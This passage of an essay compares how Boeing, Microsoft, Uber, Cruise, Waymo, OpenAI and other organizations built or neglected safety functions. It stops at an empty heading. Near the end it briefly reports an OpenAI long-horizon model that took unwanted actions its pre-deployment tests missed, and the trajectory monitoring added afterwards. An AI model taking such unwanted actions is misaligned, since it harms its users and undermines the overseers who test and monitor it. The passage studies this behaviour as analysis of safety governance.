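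Alcoa's case is encouraging for a lab that started carelessly, because it suggests that a determined leader can change the habits of a very old company. But injuries are common enough to count every month, so Alcoa's managers could quickly see whether a precaution had worked. Disasters are too rare to provide this feedback. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was falling before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. An inquiry found that managers had mistaken the falling rate for evidence that they were controlling the risk of explosions. An AI lab can likewise count small failures, such as harmful answers, without learning much about its risk of a catastrophic one.

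### Boeing and the loss of a reputation

Boeing, in contrast, had a strong reputation for engineering and lost much of it. Critics often blame its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, a rival known for controlling costs, whose managers took several of the top jobs. One of them, Harry Stonecipher, later said he had meant to run Boeing like a business instead of a great engineering firm. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters to Chicago, away from its airliner engineers in the Seattle area.

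The merger may have mattered less than critics suggest. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded by hurriedly updating its 737. Boeing might have done the same under its old managers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had also let Boeing employees do more of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. Boeing had safety problems before the merger too, as rudder faults probably caused two 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994. Nobody can measure the merger's effect directly, because we can't observe how Boeing would have developed without it.

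The updated aircraft, the 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Later in 2019, Boeing made its engineers report to the company's chief engineer instead of to the heads of the aircraft programmes. It also set up a product safety organization and a board safety committee. In 2021 it appointed its first chief aerospace safety officer.

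Boeing had thus adopted part of the Navy's structure by separating engineers from the managers responsible for schedules. But in January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Workers at the factory had opened the panel to make a repair and closed it without refitting four bolts, and Boeing could not find a record of the work. The Navy's rules are designed to catch this kind of error by removing a submarine's certification if work on a critical part goes undocumented.

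In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to convene found that Boeing's senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. It also found that the new reporting lines had made it harder for managers to interfere with employees who did certification work for the FAA, though retaliation was still possible. This suggests that the reform had improved part of the engineering side but had not yet reached the factory floor.

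Boeing kept the safety post after its first holder, Mike Delaney, and by 2025 Don Ruhmann had taken over. In June of that year, federal accident investigators blamed the missing bolts on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. In October the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 of the aircraft a month, up from the limit of 38 it had imposed after the accident. The decision reflects some renewed confidence in Boeing, but it is too early to tell whether the reforms will last.

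### Why some changes lasted

The authority to stop operations was neither enough by itself nor always necessary. NASA's safety office signed the flight certificate but could not do enough analysis to challenge the engineers. INPO cannot close a reactor, but it gathers its own evidence and takes it to people who care about the result. Both INPO and SUBSAFE attach consequences to a bad finding before any accident happens. A utility may pay more for insurance, and a submarine may have to stay in port. Responsible Care imposed no comparable penalty on a company that kept polluting.

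A safety function can sometimes take money from those it oversees. INPO's budget of about $110 million comes mainly from its members' dues, and a board dominated by utility executives approves it. The difference from NASA is that a single utility cannot easily cut INPO's budget to punish it for an unfavorable inspection. At an AI lab, a fixed share of computing time that only the board could reduce would give a safety team similar protection from any one product manager.

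Checking regularly whether a safety programme has weakened also seems important. The Navy's programme and NASA's both weakened during long periods without a loss, and both received warnings. The Navy gave its auditors more independence, while NASA left its safety offices' funding unchanged. A lab that wants a reform to last therefore needs someone to inspect the safety function itself, and managers willing to act on the findings.

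The Navy and Alcoa were both decades old when they changed, so their habits were at most weakly locked in, and a late start does not make a strong safety culture impossible. But both had leaders who could give orders and make people's careers depend on obeying them. The Navy also had no commercial competitor that could take its customers while a submarine waited for a certificate, although it had a military rival in the Soviet Union. The chief executive of an AI lab has similar authority over staff, but usually has competitors that could take the lab's customers during a delay.

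These conclusions come from a biased selection of cases. People study the Thresher, Challenger and 737 MAX disasters and Alcoa's turnaround because they were dramatic. The Columbia board chose SUBSAFE as a model because it already had an excellent record. Other organizations may have set up three independent offices and failed anyway, or added a modest safety team late and never had an accident, without anyone writing a report about them. The cases are also too few to separate the effect of an independent budget from that of a strong regulator or a determined leader.

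The studies that avoid much of this problem are less encouraging. King and Lenox examined most of an industry, including obscure companies, and found no sign that joining Responsible Care made a company reduce pollution faster. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's paper on risk officers likewise found no effect from requiring banks to appoint one. Neither study tested a safety function as powerful as SUBSAFE, which may work much better. But if most safety functions added late resemble the ones in these studies, the famous successes are a poor guide to what a typical company achieves.

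## Technology companies that added safety or security late

Microsoft, Uber's self-driving unit and the robotaxi company Cruise resemble AI labs more closely than a shipyard or a nuclear utility does. They employed young engineers, competed hard and released software quickly, in an industry where Facebook's motto was once "move fast and break things". Each strengthened its safety or security work after serious failures. By contrast, Waymo, which began as a Google project, had safety procedures almost from the start.

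### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft was 26 years old when it made security a company-wide priority. Many of its habits dated from when most personal computers were not connected to a network, but by 2001 a flaw in its software could affect millions of machines within days. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names the "I Love You" email worm, Code Red and Nimda as attacks that led to the change.

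Microsoft already had a central security group, the Secure Windows Initiative, which trained product teams and helped them review designs and code. Steve Lipner, one of the company's security managers, said in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that by late 2001 this was clearly not enough for the coming versions of Windows.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chief software architect, sent all employees a memo saying that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, noted that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it was more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the company's top leadership. The Register suspected a "PR smokescreen", since Microsoft had taken years to stop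 its Outlook email program from launching malicious attachments.

Microsoft then planned to have 7,000 programmers stop development for all of February 2002 to get security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites the New York Times. Enterprise Systems Journal (2003) reported that work on Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt". Michael Howard, a security manager at Microsoft, told Network World that security problems had delayed that product by nine months.

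This "security push" squeezed into a few weeks the work that programmers should have done throughout the project. About two years later, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, senior leaders authorized a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe what it added to each phase of a project:

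| Phase | What Microsoft added |
|---|---|
| Requirements | The central security team assigns an adviser, who sets security milestones and stays with the product team until release |
| Design | The product team works out what an attacker could reach, models the threats to each component, and plans to switch off features that most users do not need |
| Implementation | Programmers follow coding standards, scan their code with automatic tools, feed the software malformed inputs to expose errors, and review the code by hand |
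| Verification | While customers test a beta version, the team does another security push, which also covers old code from earlier versions |
| Release | The central security team reviews the product two to six months before completion |
| Support | Staff investigate newly reported flaws, issue fixes, and change the tools or reviews that missed them |

People outside the product team carried out the release review, as in the Navy's certification of submarines, and no product under the process could skip it. But Lipner and Howard say the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise". The reviewers informed the product team and senior executives how well the software would withstand an attack, so their influence depended on executives acting on bad news. In eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, Howard said that Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had ordered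 the use of the process.

Microsoft kept the central team small so that product teams would remain responsible for security. Lipner and Howard warn against relying on attempts to break into the finished software. They argue that if such a test finds many flaws, the earlier phases of development have failed, and the company should correct those phases as well as the flaws. An AI lab that does not involve its safety team until a model is ready for release depends heavily on this kind of late test.

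Windows Server 2003 was the first version of Windows to go through most of the new process. In its first 320 days on the market, Microsoft issued 9 security bulletins for it that were rated critical or important, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server. eWeek reported 24 bulletins against 62, and Howard said in an interview Microsoft published that there were 63% fewer serious vulnerabilities in the first year. The counts probably cover different periods or rely on different definitions, but the reductions range from 61% to 78%.

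All these figures come from Microsoft, and Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to draw firm conclusions from them. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and outsiders may not have searched both products equally hard. Still, the drop is large, and the new version's web server needed only one bulletin in two years. Microsoft was already older than any AI lab is today, yet it substantially changed how it built its main product within about two years.

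Microsoft could withstand the delay better than most companies. Many of its customers had built their businesses around Windows and were unlikely to leave because a new version came nine months late. But an AI lab's users can often switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service. They read messages at 22 organizations and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in.

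They had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Such a key lets its holder create digital passes that Microsoft's systems accept as proof of identity. This one should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company used to replace its keys by hand, but stopped that year after a large cloud outage. It had no automatic system to take over and no alert for keys that were too old.

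The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the break-in, using activity logs available only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key, found that it lacked evidence for it, and left the statement uncorrected for six months. The company still did not know how they had obtained the key when the board finished its review.

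The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It quoted Gates's memo and wrote that the company had "drifted away from this ethos".

A harder threat explains part of the failure. Microsoft designed its 2004 process mainly to remove flaws from software before customers installed it. By 2023 it was running email for governments on its own computers, where one stolen key could expose almost any account, and careful programming does little to help once a key is stolen. Its attackers had also changed, from people who wrote worms to a state-backed group with over twenty years of experience.

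But Microsoft's rivals faced the same threat, and comparing them with Microsoft gives the best evidence that its own choices mattered. The board found that other large cloud companies had controls that would have blocked or detected this kind of attack. Security researchers had linked the same group to a 2009 attack on Google and other companies, and the board wrote that all the other major providers had since worked to protect their systems against stolen keys.

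It is less certain that those choices amount to a relapse, because nobody measured Microsoft's security culture in both 2004 and 2023. In 2014 the company broke up its separate Trustworthy Computing group and moved the staff into other divisions, which is consistent with drift. But the teams that ran its identity systems may never have adopted the discipline that the Windows teams learned. The decision to stop replacing keys also had some support in Gates's memo, in which he asked employees to minimize downtime as well as protect data. The evidence is therefore stronger that Microsoft had fallen behind its rivals than that it had fallen below its own earlier standard.

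Microsoft announced a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. By April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months to the programme. The board had suggested that Microsoft consider putting new features aside until security improved. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* points out that, unlike in 2002, the company did not stop developing its main products.

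Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now cover 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs. The company has also removed public access from more than 732,000 resources and retired 1.4 million unused apps.

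Microsoft reported these figures itself, and they mostly count the precautions it has taken. They support the claim that it is fixing the weaknesses the board found. They are weaker evidence about its security culture, because the 2021 failure began with a choice between security and keeping a service running. A better test would be how managers respond the next time a security measure causes an outage.

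### Uber's self-driving unit

Uber created its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015. Three years later the unit had more than 1,000 employees and was testing cars on public roads, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. These details come from the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

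On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a car with a developmental automated driving system hit her. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software could not account for a pedestrian crossing there. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

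The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It was also programmed not to brake hard at all if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its own system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

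That left the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017, which let it run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber seldom checked the videos from its in-car cameras, although checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones.

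The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reports. Uber had a technical or practical reason for each decision, but a safety manager might have noticed that the company was making the car rely more on its operators while removing one of them.

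Uber stopped all road tests the day after the Tempe crash and resumed them nine months later. By then it had a separate safety department under an experienced head, and had hired an aviation safety specialist to run the operations safety team. It put two people in each car again, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and let any employee ask for a halt to testing. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

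Uber made the most visible changes within a year but expected the rest to take much longer. In May 2019 it told investigators that a full safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks, would take four to five years. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) describes the company's promise the following summer to publish more safety information.

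In December 2020, 19 months into that plan, Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and to invest $400 million in the buyer. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had cut demand for its rides. When the NTSB published its report in late 2019, the unit was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The unit never drove enough under the new rules to show whether they worked.

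### Cruise

Cruise, founded in 2013 and bought by General Motors in 2016, got further than Uber, beginning driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and charging for them from 2022. It had safety engineers, a safety management system and a published safety report, so it had not deferred safety in the way Uber had. Michigan Public (2023) reports that critics complained that its cars stopped unexpectedly and blocked traffic.

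On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also struck her. Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and moved to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day but did not tell them about the dragging. The staff planned to play a video of the whole accident and wait for questions, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's permit to run driverless cars.

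Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. Its report found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators (Cruise, 2024). Engineers and safety staff presented a detailed analysis of it to senior executives around midday on 3 October, but nobody corrected what the regulators had heard. Cruise's safety staff thus knew about the dragging but did not control what the company disclosed.

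The lawyers blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. More than 200 people had joined an online "war room", but nobody was in charge, and senior executives concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. The legal department had left a paralegal mainly responsible for the accident reports that federal regulators require.

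The report also concludes that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The lawyers who investigated said they were not assessing the safety of the cars or the company's safety processes. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that General Motors was also the law firm's client and that the report contains almost nothing about General Motors' dealings with Cruise. The findings therefore describe how Cruise's leaders handled one crisis and cannot establish whether its engineering was careless.

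The programmer Dan Luu, who summarized the report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most of them. He thinks their culture clashes with that of industries where mistakes kill people. If he is right, an AI lab that hires mainly from technology companies could pick up the same habits without any founder choosing them.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. The company announced the same month that it would hire a chief safety officer, according to Verdict. In December it dismissed nine executives and laid off about 900 people. WardsAuto reports that in February 2024 it gave the safety post to Steve Kenner, who had worked on safety at other car and self-driving companies. Cruise said he would report to its president and work directly with the board. This is a stronger position than a safety lead has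 when reporting to the head of product.

Kenner had been safety officer for ten months when General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. GM had put more than $10 billion into the business, and it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had resumed testing with human drivers but not driverless rides for the public. Nobody can say whether Kenner would have changed how the company behaved under pressure.

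### Waymo

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016, began in 2009. In an October 2010 blog post, its first public account of the work, Google wrote that every test car carried a trained driver and a second person to monitor the software. Staff drove each route by hand before a test, and the company had briefed local police. In late 2012 it hired Ron Medford, then the deputy head of the federal agency that regulates car safety, as the project's director of safety. Waymo published a full safety report in 2017, three years before it opened a driverless service to the public.

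According to these documents, Waymo had basic test procedures within its first two years and its first senior safety specialist in its fourth. These are the company's own accounts and do not prove that employees always followed the rules. But Google also gave up a possible product for safety reasons. According to its 2015 report on the project, employees who used a partly automated system on highways soon stopped paying attention to the road, so Google decided to develop only cars that did not need a human to take over. Uber's operators in Tempe had to watch the road while an automated system drove, a task Google had found people do badly.

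Waymo's safety record since then is good but not perfect. In the company's published analyses of more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo has also recalled its software several times, including in 2024 after a car hit a utility pole and in 2025 after others ran into gates and chains, though nobody was hurt in those collisions. In December 2025 it issued another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

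The amount of driving matters when comparing Waymo with Cruise. The October 2023 crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, and it came after more than five million miles. That record is weak evidence of safety, because American roads have only about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet ten times as deadly would cause an average of 0.65 deaths in five million miles, and would have about an even chance (e^−0.65, or 52%) of causing none. Waymo's 100 million miles are much stronger evidence about its cars than about its culture, since a company can build a safe car and still handle a rare disaster badly.

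Waymo's success may also have causes other than its early start. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned enough from advertising to fund more than a decade of work with little revenue, and in 2024 it promised up to $5 billion more. Uber's self-driving unit had its fatal crash three years after it was founded, when Uber was losing money and preparing to go public. General Motors was rich enough to spend billions on Cruise but gave up after eight years. An owner that will wait years for a profit makes it easier both to start safety work early and to keep a second person in the car.

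### What the timing changed

Microsoft's case is the clearest evidence against strong lock-in at a technology company. Programmers there changed decades-old habits when the company's leaders halted the programmers' other work and made the new process compulsory. Uber's unit also reorganized its testing in nine months, although it was small and mostly idle by then. Both companies adopted better procedures without having been careful from the beginning.

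The self-driving companies had much less time to benefit from late reforms. Such reforms often begin after an accident, which can also make the company lose its permits, its reputation and its owner's support. Microsoft survived the worm attacks on its software and then had twenty years to improve, decline and try again, while Cruise lost its California permit within a month of its accident. A founder who plans to build a safety function after the first serious failure is assuming that the company will survive long enough to finish building it.

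It is unclear whether the crashes caused either closure, because both owners also had financial reasons to leave the business. Waymo is only one company, and it also had a patient owner, so its early start on safety may not explain why it fared better. A fairer comparison would need a self-driving company that started carelessly, reformed after a crash, and then drove as many miles as Waymo has.

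## OpenAI: early safety promises and pressure to move fast

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with no product to sell. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, discussed safety before they hired anyone. Unlike Uber's self-driving unit, then, OpenAI did not defer the subject. But the founders also wanted results quickly, and several people who later left OpenAI's safety teams say the company put speed ahead of safety. OpenAI's leaders deny it. If the critics are right, the founders' emphasis on speed lasted much better than their concern for safety.

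### The promised veto

In June 2015 Altman emailed Musk a plan for a lab that would start with seven to ten people. He wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to The Verge (2026), which listed the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an email on 20 November, Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published this email and others from its early years to rebut Musk's claims, so the selection is not neutral.

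Altman's rule would have given the board authority to stop releases before the lab had anything to release. OpenAI probably never adopted it in that form. The bylaws in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, have headings for members, directors, committees, officers, conflicts of interest and grants, but none for safety or the release of technology. The bylaws place all of OpenAI's activities under the board's ultimate direction, which would have let directors block a release they had heard about. Altman's rule would also have required researchers to ask first. Such a clause could still appear under one of the bylaws' other headings or in the employment contracts.

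OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing technology that benefits the public, but does not mention safety. The registration form includes a general statement that OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI.

OpenAI had people working on safety in its first years, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Christiano led its work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. In June 2017, researchers from OpenAI and its rival DeepMind published a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. The young lab had principles and safety researchers, but apparently no written procedure for stopping a release.

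### Urgency in the first months

In February 2016, when OpenAI was about ten weeks old, Musk wrote to Sutskever and the others that they should "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency". He was worried about DeepMind, which Google owned, and thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice. Sutskever replied that the existing team could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a result that changed the field would be harder and take longer.

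On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most valuable work better than people. The list had four items:

- the best AI results in the field every year
- an increase from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, the chips on which researchers train AI, as soon as possible
- growth from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020
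- an overwhelming advantage in hardware

None of the four is safety work, but Sutskever was listing what the lab was short of, and he may not have thought it was short of safety researchers. The same email reports progress on defending image-recognition systems against adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them. He expected to solve the problem completely by the end of August, which proved far too optimistic. The list is better evidence of how OpenAI planned than of what its staff worked on. OpenAI had numbers and dates for chips and staff but not for its safety goal.

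Brockman's account of the founding suggests the same. The page for his Farnam Street podcast interview, *Greg Brockman*, describes a 2015 gathering in Napa that produced a three-step technical plan, which OpenAI has followed for a decade. Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, a machine-made summary of the interview, lists the steps as solving reinforcement learning, solving unsupervised learning, and gradually learning more complicated things. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In unsupervised learning, it finds patterns in unlabelled data.

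Founders can leave safety out of a technical plan without having forgotten it. Brockman was also describing the plan about ten years later, and like the founders in the Stanford interviews, he may remember it as closer to what the company later did than it was. He has said elsewhere that safety was one of his reasons for starting OpenAI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled running a weekly reading group on the long-term future of AI at Stripe, the payments company where he worked before OpenAI.

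Stripe may also have influenced how OpenAI works. Brockman told Stratechery with some pride that Stripe's staff had once stayed up all night to finish a connection to the credit card networks that was supposed to take nine months. "As a startup, every day matters", he said. None of them were payments experts, and he thought that learning an unfamiliar field from first principles was a skill he could apply to AI. This resembles how other founders have copied their former employers, but one founder's recollection is not enough to establish how much OpenAI took from Stripe.

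### Chips, investors and the charter

OpenAI's need for money arose after its founding, when its researchers learned how much progress depended on large experiments. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people. Sixteen months later he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. By then OpenAI had concluded that it would need billions of dollars, more than its founders thought a nonprofit could raise. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed in 2017 that it needed a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it, and Musk left in February 2018.

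That year OpenAI published its charter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed a later restructuring, quotes its central promise to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The charter also made a promise few companies make, to stop competing with and start helping another safety-minded project if it came close to building AGI first. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns and put the nonprofit in control of it. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, places such arrangements among the most ambitious attempts to let a board consider interests besides profit.

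Safety concerns still affected at least one release. In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. But at about the same time, it was negotiating an investment from Microsoft that tested the charter.

The main source for that dispute is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They drew partly on memos by Sutskever and Amodei that, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The blogger thezvi quotes the article at length in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei had given Altman a ranked list of safety demands, headed by the promise to merge with and assist a rival. Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let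 Microsoft block any merger, and he told the reporters that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed".

Farrow and Marantz report that when Amodei confronted Altman about the provision, Altman denied it existed. Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this. A power to block mergers would not have stopped OpenAI from helping a rival in other ways, so the 80% is Amodei's own judgment of the damage. But the provision gave an investor a say over a safety promise within about a year of the charter.

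Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic, so OpenAI lost early employees who cared most about the promise. Such employees had previously been able to restrain OpenAI's leaders. According to Farrow and Marantz, quoted by thezvi, executives had a plan to raise money by setting governments against each other, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan. Employees can protect a founding value by threatening to resign, but if they do resign, fewer people remain to defend it.

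### The board uses its power

By the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had rules for checking models before release. Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft nevertheless released an early version of the chatbot in India without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning this. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it from an employee as she was leaving a meeting. The review was partly decoupled from the work, since a business partner could skip it without the board hearing of it.

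The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, then a director, had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence that Altman and Brockman should not run the company. He concluded that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". On a call after the dismissal, directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call said he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he did not recall the exchange.

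Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Brockman resigned the day he heard of it and began planning a new company with Altman, and most of the staff were ready to follow them. Although the board had the authority to remove a chief executive, it needed the researchers to run the lab. Brockman told Stratechery that the crisis came from interpersonal tensions that the company had failed to deal with in time, and that OpenAI has since resolved much of what he called its "management debt".

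The directors acted because they doubted they could trust Altman, not because a particular model had tested badly. Staff might accept a two-week launch delay more readily than the loss of their chief executive. The episode is still a warning for any lab that relies on its board's formal powers, since directors who expect a revolt may hesitate to use them. OpenAI released no written report of the review that followed. Altman told the reporters he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had been briefed on it orally, but a person with direct knowledge called that claim a lie.

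### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, a few months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". This promise was much more concrete than the ones from 2015, because OpenAI named a resource that other teams also wanted.

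Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers on the team believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

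The two percentages have different bases, so they do not by themselves prove that OpenAI broke its promise. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power when it made the announcement, it would have owed the team 20 units, which would be only 2% of the total if the total later grew to 1,000. But OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow at least tenfold in the less than a year that the team lasted. Murati's reported answer also makes this explanation unlikely, since she did not say that OpenAI had kept the promise.

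Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that OpenAI had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He later told Farrow and Marantz that OpenAI's promise of computing power had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Promising a scarce resource can keep safety researchers at a lab for a while even if managers never deliver it, but those researchers may be harder to persuade the next time.

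### Teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI has reorganized its safety function repeatedly since then. The main changes, as Gizmodo and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describe them, are these:

| Date | Team or area | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage left after more than six years, and his team moved to other departments |
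| 2025 | Catastrophic risk | The official in charge stepped down |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded the team, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" |
| July 2026 | Safety teams | Achiam resigned, and Johannes Heidecke, who led several safety teams, also left |

The people who had reported to Heidecke moved under Mia Glaese, a vice president, so their work did not end with his departure. Dissolving a team can even help if its members go to work beside the engineers who build the products. But after such a change, a new safety leader has to settle again which meetings to attend, how much computing power to expect and whose decisions to challenge. The departures also do not show whether OpenAI employed more or fewer safety staff at the end than at the beginning.

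Some of those who left said it had become harder to object. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she called false, and told the Wall Street Journal that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised (CNN, 2026).

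These accounts come from people who left, and employees satisfied with the safety work have less reason to talk to reporters. Still, several people who held different jobs at different times complained about pressure from products, so personal grievance is unlikely to explain all of the complaints.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's leaders argue that releasing products often is compatible with safety. Under their approach, which they call iterative deployment, the company releases a system that is more capable than the last but still limited, watches how people use and misuse it, and improves the safeguards before releasing a stronger one. The public also gets time to adapt to each step. Without such releases, they argue, OpenAI would have to predict every danger in the laboratory and then give people a very powerful system all at once.

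Brockman's example is the misuse of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. According to Summify, people used it to produce medical spam, a problem OpenAI had not expected but then dealt with. He said the approach was a way to learn from the real world, not an excuse for recklessness. The argument resembles Hanson's case for waiting, because both assume that people learn to control a system mainly by working with it in detail. But OpenAI's version requires somebody to keep building and releasing the systems, so it supports a fast schedule, while Hanson's supports patience.

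OpenAI has not always released a model as soon as it could. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that the company waited about six months to launch it. In the meantime it launched ChatGPT with an older model, partly to find out whether its computers could serve a large number of users. A lab that cared only about speed would probably not have waited that long to launch GPT-4, however much of the time went to safety.

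OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a more recent case, in which the company gave a few of its own staff access to a model that could work on difficult problems for a long time. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI sees this as support for iterative deployment, and it is a good example of the method working. But the original tests missed serious problems in a new kind of system, and the method was safe here because few people had access and the failures were small enough to undo.

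### Robinson's objection

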